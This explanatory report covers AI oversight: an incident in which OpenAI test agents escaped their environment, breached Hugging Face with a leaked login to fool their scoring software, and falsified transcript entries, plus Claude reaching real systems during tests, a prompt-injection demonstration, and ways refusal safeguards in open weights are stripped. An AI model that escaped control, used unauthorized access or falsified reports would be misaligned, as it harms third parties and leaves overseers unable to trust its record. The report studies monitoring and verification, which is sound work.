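Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were the intruder.

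The previous section's formula for exposure adds the time a host takes to detect misuse to the time it takes to cut it off. OpenAI was fairly quick to cut it off. According to the timeline in its technical report, the third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. But the first alert had come 22 days earlier. Detection time therefore includes the time people take to understand an alert, as well as the time the software takes to raise it.

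After the second alert, OpenAI's staff removed shared login details, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the server. But they treated the problem as a security flaw in the server and did not ask what the agents might try next, and by 8 July the agents had found another way out. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July alert did not know about the agents' messages to each other or understand how much they mattered, although an internal team had seen them in May. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

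The agents' written reasoning contained plainer warnings. One wrote during the attack that it was using a leaked login against another company and that "this is arguably unauthorized." OpenAI already had software that monitored models' reasoning, but used it mainly on its employees' use of coding agents, not on research tests.

It has since extended that monitoring to tests and training. The software should now notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging something, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June the on-call staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would need a good reason to let it continue.

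OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had studied this incident to improve the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour. Detecting a new incident would be harder, since it may look different.

The agents also tried to deceive the software that graded them. Outside investigators found small-scale false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked. But OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed reached the logs that its monitors see. A hash tree would not settle this disagreement, because it protects a false entry just as well as a true one.

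### A log that hosted models would not read

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events from an intrusion. People would normally need days to work through that many, so the company turned to AI models. It tried hosted models first, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Within hours, staff had used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the timeline and find out which passwords and keys the intruder had touched.

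Because Hugging Face ran the model privately, the log, which referred to some of the company's credentials, also never left the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack. This advice suits its business, since it distributes open models, but it also wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

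OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the hosted models were able to do the work, but their providers could not check who was asking or where the log had come from. If Hugging Face could have proved that the log came from its own servers and that its security team had sent it, a provider could have made a narrow exception. OpenMined, a non-profit, is developing technology for this kind of proof and so has a reason to favour it.

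OpenAI already runs a programme that offers a partial solution. It gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models' hacking capabilities, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to it after the attack. A company that joins before an attack might avoid the delay, but small companies may never think of joining. A defender would also still have to send a sensitive log to someone else, possibly the company whose agents had broken in.

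Hugging Face's detection worked better than OpenAI's but was also imperfect. A language model that sorts the company's security signals flagged the intrusion. The intruder spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### Misuse that monitoring caught

Other logs have led to action. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", CBS News reported. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The cautious wording doesn't establish that anyone was close to making a weapon. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would have had no record, which is one reason misuse of open models is rarely seen.

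Anthropic can count the accounts it bans but not the ones it misses. A blog post about the company's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. After disclosing the gap, the company raised its estimate of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but the estimate stayed within the range it calls low.

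Anthropic has also been slow to find problems in its own tests. Claude models got into other organisations' real systems four times during hacking tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the partner's set-up was connected to the internet by mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts, which found three of the incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident, from January, in August while collecting material for the evaluation group METR.

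The transcript of the January incident had therefore existed for about seven months before anyone recognised what it contained. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the EU's minimum retention period for high-risk systems, the evidence would probably have been lost.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Simple software looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, although it depends on the software having flagged the right transcripts and on one Claude model recognising misbehaviour by others. No human team could have read the whole set, which would take six people more than 450 years if each read one transcript a minute for eight hours every day.

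### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, only a developer's own staff could read most of these records. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI gave access to three outsiders: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days on OpenAI's premises, during which the company shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their findings, but they say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

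Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack and believed that the intruder wanted to steal the answers to its test, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues could also read what the agents wrote before acting, and they concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. A log of actions alone would have supported the wrong explanation, and someone relying on it might have protected the answers and left the scoring software exposed.

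The investigators had agreed to study the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine OpenAI's investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. Therefore, only OpenAI has explained why staff let the test continue after the June alert, and that decision matters more for judging the company's oversight than why the agents acted as they did.

Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026, when it announced that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that material and publish their conclusions, and says they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

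Six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what the company removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

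The METR team cannot see customer data. This protects customers' privacy but keeps the team from reading conversations from the accounts that Anthropic banned over biological weapons. The team can study how Anthropic uses its models internally, where the company's own agents might misbehave, but the public has to rely on Anthropic's own report of what its customers did.

The team is also small. Anthropic had likened the team to bank examiners, but large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. The evaluators can search transcripts with software, as Anthropic does, so they don't have to read everything, but Krell is right that they will have to leave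 some areas unexamined. CNA also reports concern about independence, since the companies choose who reviews them.

Redactions can still weaken the findings. In a separate project, METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. It published its main conclusion, that the pace had roughly doubled in a year, but Anthropic's redactions limited the detail it could give, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

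METR gave its clearest judgement on Anthropic's monitoring on 20 October, in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

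The reviewers had agreed to the work before the new arrangement began, so they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not inspect the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

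## How outsiders can verify which model is running and under what safeguards

METR's staff can test a model inside Anthropic, but a customer who later sends that model a question cannot tell whether it wrote the reply. A company that resells access might pass the question to a cheaper model, or an attacker might change the answer before it reaches the customer. Anthropic described both possibilities in a November 2026 post, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

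Hosts have a commercial reason to cheat. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to do it. A host can substitute a smaller model, run the right model with less precise numbers to save computing, or bill customers for hidden reasoning that never took place. A host could also show inspectors a well-behaved model and give customers a different one, which may matter more for safety. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a version of this called fairwashing, in which a provider replaces a biased model with an unbiased one during an audit.

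Asking more questions may not help, because different systems can produce exactly the same outputs, as Camargo (2026) proves in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*. Suppose a model answers a certain question "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" 20 per cent. If the host multiplies the first probability by 0.5/0.8 and the second by 0.5/0.2, users get each answer half the time. A different, unadjusted model could also give each answer half the time. In general, a host can turn a model's probabilities P(w) into any others, Q(w), by multiplying each by Q(w)/P(w), as long as the model gives some chance to every word the host needs. Someone who sees only the answers therefore can't tell whether they reflect the weights or something the host has added. Camargo does not claim that any large provider secretly does this.

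### Attestation step by step

Hardware can provide evidence that the answers cannot. Suppose a hospital wants to check that a cloud company is running an approved model with an approved filter. The check has four steps:

1. **Measure the software.** When the protected machine starts, it hashes the firmware and software it loads. These hashes are called measurements. The software can then hash the weights and the filter's settings too.
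2. **Sign the measurements.** The processor signs them with a private key that its manufacturer built into the chip.
3. **Compare them with published values.** The hospital checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and checks that the measurements match those published for the approved version.
4. **Bind the statement to the connection.** The signed statement includes a fingerprint of the certificate that secures the hospital's connection, so the hospital knows that it is talking to the machine that was measured.

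Without the last step, the cloud company could set up one machine correctly, forward its genuine statement to every customer, and answer their requests from other machines. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026) describes a commercial service that includes this step. Intel checks the machine in that service, so customers do not have to rely on the host's own signed statement about itself.

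The measurements must also cover the model and its safeguards. If they cover only the operating system, the host can load any model and still pass. Camargo would have the hardware sign the time and hashes of the weights, the filters and other rules applied while the model runs, the settings for choosing words, and the serving code. A hash of the weights alone would not have revealed, for example, the new classifier that Anthropic put around Fable 5 in July.

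A company can also prove that it used a filter without revealing the rest of its system. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) puts a publicly known filter inside a protected wrapper program and loads the company's private agent into the same wrapper. All the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the wrapper. Each reply comes with a signed statement containing a hash of the question and answer, and the user can check that the expected wrapper produced the statement. This proves that the filter ran, but the filter may still have missed something harmful.

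The protection no longer has to slow a model down much. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports up to 98 per cent of normal speed on its Blackwell chips, though this is the vendor's own best figure. Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20 per cent on the older H100. The attestation usually happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual requests. Guo and colleagues also note that hosts using other chips, such as Google's or Huawei's, would need to make costly changes to their systems.

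Anyone who relies on attestation must trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's defences. Researchers have broken some of these defences, for example by extracting secrets from a chip's timing or by tampering with its memory. The measurements identify the software and firmware version, so users can reject a version with a known flaw.

### Attaching a test result to a model

Attestation identifies a model but does not show how it performed in tests. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, connect the two. They assume that the developer will not show its weights to the auditor, and that the auditor will not show its test questions to the developer, who could train the model on them. Both therefore send their material, encrypted, to a trusted execution environment, which they call an enclave. The system has three protocols:

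- **Prepare.** The developer may need a compressed model that fits in the enclave. The enclave receives the full model, compresses it, and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions.
- **Audit.** The enclave receives the model, the test questions and the code that marks the answers. It runs the test and publishes only the overall score, with a signed statement linking the score to that model and that test.
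- **Inference.** A user connects to an enclave, which loads the model and refuses to continue if its hash differs from the audited one. Each reply comes with a statement linking the model, the test score, the question and the answer.

The enclave publishes the statements from the first two protocols in a tamper-evident log, where users can look up the score. A user who receives a harmful answer can show a regulator the last kind of statement as evidence that an audited model produced the answer.

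Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Their enclaves, on Amazon's cloud, had no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. They sent 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared the results with those of the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU:

| | Compressed model in an enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
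|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on a safety test | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it used ordinary processors, which cost about 22 times as much as the GPU even without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to reduce the overall difference to about five times. NVIDIA's later figures suggest it could be much smaller.

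Model size was another limit, because in 2025 protected GPUs could not work together on one model. NVIDIA now supports up to eight protected GPUs working together, which is enough for many models. But Mozilla's suggested set-up for Kimi K3 has at least 64 chips, so the protection would have to extend across several machines.

Compression also weakens the result. The Prepare protocol lets a developer test the compressed model and deploy the full one, treating the test as a good approximation. The two models' toxicity scores were close, but their knowledge scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, partly because the two set-ups also allowed different amounts of text. A model that is better at general knowledge might also be better at something dangerous, so a regulator would have reason to require a test of the full model.

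### Proof without trusted hardware

A provider can prove mathematically that a particular model produced a reply, without relying on a chip manufacturer. It first publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. With each reply, it sends a proof that those weights produced that reply from the customer's question. The customer can check the proof without having the weights or repeating the whole computation.

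Until recently, this was impractical for large models. Anchuri and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that full proofs still seemed infeasible, and cited a system that needed about 15 minutes for a model with up to 13 billion weights. In November Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

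According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens per second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 9 seconds. The proof is about 19 megabytes and takes the customer's computer about 17 seconds to check. The provider also needs about 39 minutes to prepare a commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests.

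The main obstacle is that proving a reply takes about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it. FlashProve also proves only what the model did, so a filter that runs as a separate program would need its own proof or an attestation. The team verified the method in the proof-checking language Lean but does not promise that the published code exactly matches the verified version.

### Checking a random sample

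A provider does not have to prove every reply. If it proved one in 1,000, chosen at random, FlashProve would add about 7 per cent to its computing. If a fraction *f* of replies come from the wrong model, and each audit of such a reply detects it with probability *d*, the chance that *n* random audits catch at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ

Suppose a host substitutes a cheaper model for 1 per cent of its replies, and every audit is conclusive. Each audit then has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 300 audits all find nothing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the auditor has about a 95 per cent chance of catching the host. The host's total traffic does not matter, so 300 audits work as well for a billion replies as for a million. Rarer cheating and weaker tests require more audits:

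| Share of replies from the wrong model | Chance that an audit detects one | Audits needed for a 95% chance of catching the host |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 10% | 1% | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 1% | About 30,000 |
| One in a million | 100% | About 3 million |

Sampling works well against a host that cheats to save money, because the host has to cheat often for the savings to matter, but it works badly against one that removes the safeguards for a single favoured customer. The host also must not be able to recognise the auditor, or it could follow the rules only during audits.

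IMMACULATE uses this kind of sampling, but it first has to account for rounding differences. Before choosing each token, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. GPUs round these scores slightly differently from run to run, and a tiny difference can change one token and then the rest of the answer. An auditor who reran the model could therefore get a different answer even if the host had been honest.

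In Guo and colleagues' scheme, the provider commits to the full-precision model in advance. For each reply, it records the logits and sends the customer a commitment to them, so that it cannot change them later. The auditor sends an ordinary-looking request and asks for proof only after receiving the reply. The provider must then rerun the full-precision model, forcing it to choose the same tokens as in the original reply, and prove how far the two sets of logits differ at each step. Rounding in an honest run usually produces small differences, while another model produces many large ones.

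In tests, a single audit caught 42 to 99 per cent of replies in which a smaller model had replaced Llama 3 70B or Qwen3-32B. It caught only about 1 to 10 per cent of replies from the right model run at lower precision. Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 replies from a correctly run model would fail the audit, but they relied on a statistical model for this rate because they had tested only a few thousand replies.

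Recording the logits reduced the provider's output by 0.3 to 1 per cent. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original reply, but few replies need one. The method is meant to work without trusted hardware, but the prototype produced its proofs in an Intel enclave, so anyone checking them still has to trust Intel. A provider could use a mathematical proof instead, but that would take more computation.

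Guo and colleagues designed the method to catch hosts that cheat on at least 10 per cent of requests to save or make money. The method checks the model's arithmetic but not whether a separate filter ran, so a regulator would need another check for safeguards.

### Opening a few steps of a computation

Anchuri and colleagues save work in a different way, by checking only part of the computation behind a reply. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the layer before:

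*a*ⱼ = φ(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ)

A unit's value *a*ⱼ comes from multiplying each incoming value *a*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢⱼ, adding the results and applying a fixed function φ. The server commits to all the values with a hash tree, so it cannot change them afterwards. The customer then picks a random unit in the output layer, and the server reveals that unit's value, incoming values and weights.

Suppose the incoming values are 2 and 3, the weights are 0.5 and 1, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The unit's value should be 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 4. If the server has committed to 5.2, it has not run the promised model. If the value is correct, the customer picks one of the incoming units at random and checks it the same way, repeating this until the checks reach the question itself.

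Checking a single random unit would be less reliable. In the experiments, differences between models mostly appeared in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would often miss them. Following a path from the answer back to the question covers both early and later layers.

This takes the server milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. When Anchuri and colleagues compared models that behaved very differently, including in tests with Llama-2-7B, the method always distinguished them. They also tried to forge the values in several ways, and the check caught these attempts. This is good evidence, but it does not rule out a cleverer forgery. They also claim only that the method detects substantially different models, so it might miss a copy fine-tuned just enough to answer a few dangerous questions.

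The server reveals some weights and internal values each time, which a closed developer would want to avoid. The method is better suited to independent hosts of open-weight models, because those weights are already public.

### Privacy and safety monitoring

Enclaves can also hide customers' questions from the host, which protects privacy but removes the logs the host uses to find misuse. One solution is to run the safety checks automatically and report very little to the host. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a problem but do not see the text, which either stays with the customer or is encrypted with keys the customer controls.

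Similarly, Anthropic now lets business customers keep the required 30 days of Mythos and Fable records in their own cloud storage, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Anthropic's software periodically scans the records and alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot read the records. The customer then decides how to respond. This works well if an outsider has stolen the customer's login, but badly if the customer is responsible for the misuse.

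Customers also need a way to check that nothing else leaves the enclave. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a rule called "confine or declare". Under this rule, a customer's data must stay in the enclave unless the system first records, in a log the customer can read, exactly what it will send, to whom and why.

In one demonstration, a user tells an AI agent to keep a reference number secret, then asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the number to another address, and the agent obeys without telling the user. The system does not prevent the leak, but its log shows the user the request containing the number, so the user can discover the leak and ask the provider to investigate.

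A dishonest provider might try to hide a disclosure by running two copies of the logging service. The agent would write to one copy while the user read the other. Both would pass attestation, because both run the right software, and neither log would show signs of tampering. In Shiina and colleagues' design, each log creates its own signing key inside its enclave. Before sending any data, the user checks which key the agent's log has, and later accepts only records signed with that key.

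In a test with 723 tasks that often used outside services, this added 0.44 per cent to the average time. The system relies on the assumption that a provider will not send itself secrets in code, because the coded message would remain in the log for someone to find. It also helps only customers who read their logs or use software to read them.

### Which providers offer it

Few large providers let customers verify the models they sell. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026. Google and Amazon rented out protected machines on which customers could run their own software, but neither offered attested access to the models sold through its AI service. Ansari found no documentation of confidential inference at Anthropic or OpenAI. He judged that the technology for attested inference already existed, that providers' product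 decisions were the obstacle, and that providers could offer it within two to three years.

In late November OpenAI was testing Private Inference with a small group of companies and had given no date for a wider launch. The product processes business customers' requests in protected hardware. It is mainly meant to keep data private, and customers could use it to verify the model only if the attestation also covered the weights and filters. Shiina and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure also has a confidential inference service. Anthropic has published research on confidential inference, as well as FlashProve.

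Smaller companies have gone further, often with open-weight models. 0G (2026) says it runs Z.ai's GLM-5 in protected machines and signs every reply with a key created inside them. Confer, an assistant from the founder of the messaging service Signal, uses open-source software that users can verify, according to an Ars Technica article republished by SoylentNews. These companies sell privacy, so they gain more from attestation than a large developer whose customers already trust it.

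The evidence would be more useful if customers could compare it across providers. OPAQUE (2026), which sells confidential computing, worked with AMD, Intel and others on TRACE, a common format for recording which software ran, which rules applied and which tools an agent used. Other problems will remain even with a common format. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work in this area, lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the open difficulties. Each update changes the software's measurements, so somebody has to review the new version and publish its values before customers can rely on it.

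### What outsiders can compare the hash with

Open weights are easier to verify. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, compute the file's hash and compare it with the one in a host's attestation. This takes storage space and some time but no AI chips. If the hashes match, what researchers have learned about the public weights also applies to the host's copy. Someone with enough hardware can also run their own copy on the same questions as the host's and compare the answers.

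Hosts often compress an open model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash even if they have done nothing wrong. The host could then publish the compressed file, or use something like the Prepare protocol to prove that the compressed version came from the original. A company that runs an open model on its own hardware still has to give outsiders evidence of what it is running because, as OPAQUE points out, having the weights does not prove that the company used the approved version.

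Outsiders cannot compute the hash of a closed model's weights, so they depend on the developer's commitment to one. A match with that commitment shows only that the model answering today is the one the developer committed to earlier. To learn anything about its safety, outsiders need a trusted evaluator to have tested that same model. For example, METR could publish the hash of a model it had tested inside Anthropic, and customers could check that their answers came from the same weights. Anthropic would not have to publish the weights, but customers would have to trust METR's findings because they could not repeat the tests.

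### What verification leaves open

A verified model can still be dangerous. An operator could truthfully attest that it is running one of the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, exactly as published and with no filters. Attestation also can't detect a mistake in software that everyone has approved. OpenAI could have attested the environment in which it tested its hacking agents, and the agents might still have escaped the same way.

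Verification also can't rule out other, unverified copies of a model. A host could run one attested server for inspectors and a hundred ordinary ones for everyone else. Customers who check their own connections would notice, but most people will never check. A criminal group that downloads an open-weight model can run it on hardware without attestation. Developers of closed models have unverified copies too, including those they use for research and testing.

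*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the checks into AI chips, so that operators could not avoid them as easily. A tamper-proof case would enclose each chip and a second processor that controls what goes in and out. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently. The second processor could report on the chip's use, enforce rules, and stop the chip from working if its owner did not install regular updates, perhaps every three months.

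A developer could then send an encrypted model to a customer's own data centre, where it would run only on approved chips with its safeguards in place. The customer could use the model without the developer watching, but could not copy it or remove its filters. This would give the customer some of the independence of open weights, though not the freedom to study or change the model. Whoever set the chips' rules would have great power over everyone who used them, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that several governments might have to agree to any change to those rules.

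Nobody has yet built a complete version. The cases would have to withstand attacks by governments, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. They also expect the system to cover only the most advanced AI, so smaller models would still run on ordinary hardware. Chips that companies already own would have no such cases, and a published model could keep running on them for years.

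Ansari studied 20 tools for controlling models in use, including attestation, filters and access controls. Fifteen already had some commercial technology behind them, but he rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

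## Whether safeguards can survive in published weights

Filters, account bans and attestation all depend on whoever runs the model, so a person who downloads the weights can run it without them. Every copy of the weights includes any safeguards built into them. If a developer could train a model that was unable to help with a weapon however someone ran it, publishing the weights would reduce safety much less than advocates of closed models fear.

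Most developers rely on refusals, which they train into a model after it has learned most of what it knows. Some also remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. Researchers are working on training methods that make a model harder to modify, or that keep risky knowledge in parts a developer can delete before publishing the rest.

### Trained refusals

To teach a model to refuse, a developer gives it examples of harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This changes what the model does with its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. An attacker therefore only has to undo the refusal training and doesn't have to teach the model anything about weapons or hacking.

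Anthropic tested the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model that is especially good at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple methods got past these safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 did refuse when the researchers asked it directly for help with an attack, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

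The 100 per cent figure is for a copy whose refusals Anthropic had removed. As ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* points out, the percentages come from different test conditions, so they do not mean that the released model's safeguards always fail.

Removing the refusals took about 2,200 GPU-hours, which cost about $4,400. The altered model refused about 3 per cent of harmful requests on one standard test and 2 per cent on another, while the original had refused more than 90 per cent on both. On a third test, the altered model refused 12 per cent. It did about as well as the original in science, and its score fell by only a few per cent on some hacking tests, so an attacker would give up very little of the model's ability.

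A small criminal gang could afford $4,400, but most people would not have to pay it, because once one person has removed the refusals and shared the result, everyone else can download it. Kumari reports that several developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in these results. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* called them unsurprising because altered open models are already common, and noted how much computing power a model as large as GLM-5.3 needs. But the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash also refused only 14 per cent of harmful requests after Anthropic altered it.

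Claude did better in the comparison, but it runs behind Anthropic's classifiers. Its result therefore shows the advantage of hosting and gives little evidence of whether its refusals would survive if Anthropic published the weights. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning can undo the refusals of any model, which would include Claude.

Testers who don't sell models have also found weak refusals in open models. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. British and American government evaluators found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks, TechInformed reports. These developers had apparently not trained strong refusals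 in the first place, which is a different failure from losing them after publication and one that a developer can fix in its next model.

Better training would not stop people from bypassing safeguards in published weights. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concluded in July that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around even robust safeguards, and Z.ai accepts that it cannot control how people modify its GLM-5.3 model, Axios reports.

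Refusals are still worth having in an open model. A hospital that runs one for its patients wants it to refuse dangerous requests and has no reason to remove its refusal training. Refusals also deter curious people who are unwilling to make any effort. They offer little protection against people determined to misuse the model, whom advocates of closed weights worry about most.

### Filtering the training data

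A developer can use software to find dangerous material in the training data and remove it before training starts. If the model never learns how to make a pathogen more dangerous, it can't provide that knowledge even after its refusals are removed, so an attacker has to supply it.

The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered data. Their filter first ran a quick search for certain biological terms to pick out documents that might be dangerous, and a classifier then judged many of those documents more carefully. The filtering needed less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model, as Casper and colleagues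 note, but it also removed many harmless documents.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training (each a small adjustment to the weights after processing a batch of text), covering 300 million tokens. The UK AI Security Institute says filtering was more than 10 times as effective against such attacks as defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. It adds that separate work by Anthropic also found that filtering reduced harmful abilities and preserved useful ones.

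This is much better than refusals have managed, but it may not be enough. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Computing is therefore a weak barrier, and an attacker's main difficulty may be finding the right material to train on, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be. A beginner may not know which papers matter or which contain mistakes, but an expert who does could restore the missing knowledge and publish the result, as other people published GLM-5.3 without its refusals.

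An attacker may not need to retrain the model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave them a text containing the answer, such as a textbook passage or a scientific paper. A model with a search tool might find that text itself. Human experts search their own field better than beginners, so a model that knows no virology may search the virology literature badly. But Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

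Answering a question from a textbook passage is much easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work, the kind of help that worries Amodei. The filtered models may therefore be safer than this result suggests, but the experiment doesn't test them on such guidance.

Model size is another reason for caution. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in the study, and larger models may learn more from each example. If a filter removes 99 per cent of a million dangerous documents from a developer's training data, 10,000 remain. A large model might learn a good deal from those even if a small one would learn almost nothing. Casper and colleagues do not know whether larger models will need more thorough filtering.

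Wallace and colleagues found that a form of data filtering did not work for a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. It is hard to say why, because developers often do not publish how much data they removed or how much computing they spent on the filter.

According to Casper and colleagues, the effect of filtering training data seems to last when the filter removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrow scientific topic or a general tendency such as rudeness. A model can probably work out a missing topic from neighbouring ones. To prevent this in biology, a developer would also have to remove a lot of ordinary material, which would make the model less useful to medical researchers.

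### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Many customers would accept that tradeoff. A model doesn't need advanced virology to write software or answer letters, and a biologist could use another model, perhaps through an account that requires proof of identity. Hacking is different because it uses much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

Programmers need some of the same knowledge that attackers use. For example, a program might set aside room for 100 characters but not check how many a user types, so someone who types 200 may overwrite other parts of the computer's memory. A programmer has to understand this mistake to avoid it, a tester to find it, and an attacker to exploit it. A filter could remove every manual on breaking into computers from the training data, but if it also removed everything about memory errors, the model would write worse software. If it left that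 material in, a capable model might still work out how to attack from what remained.

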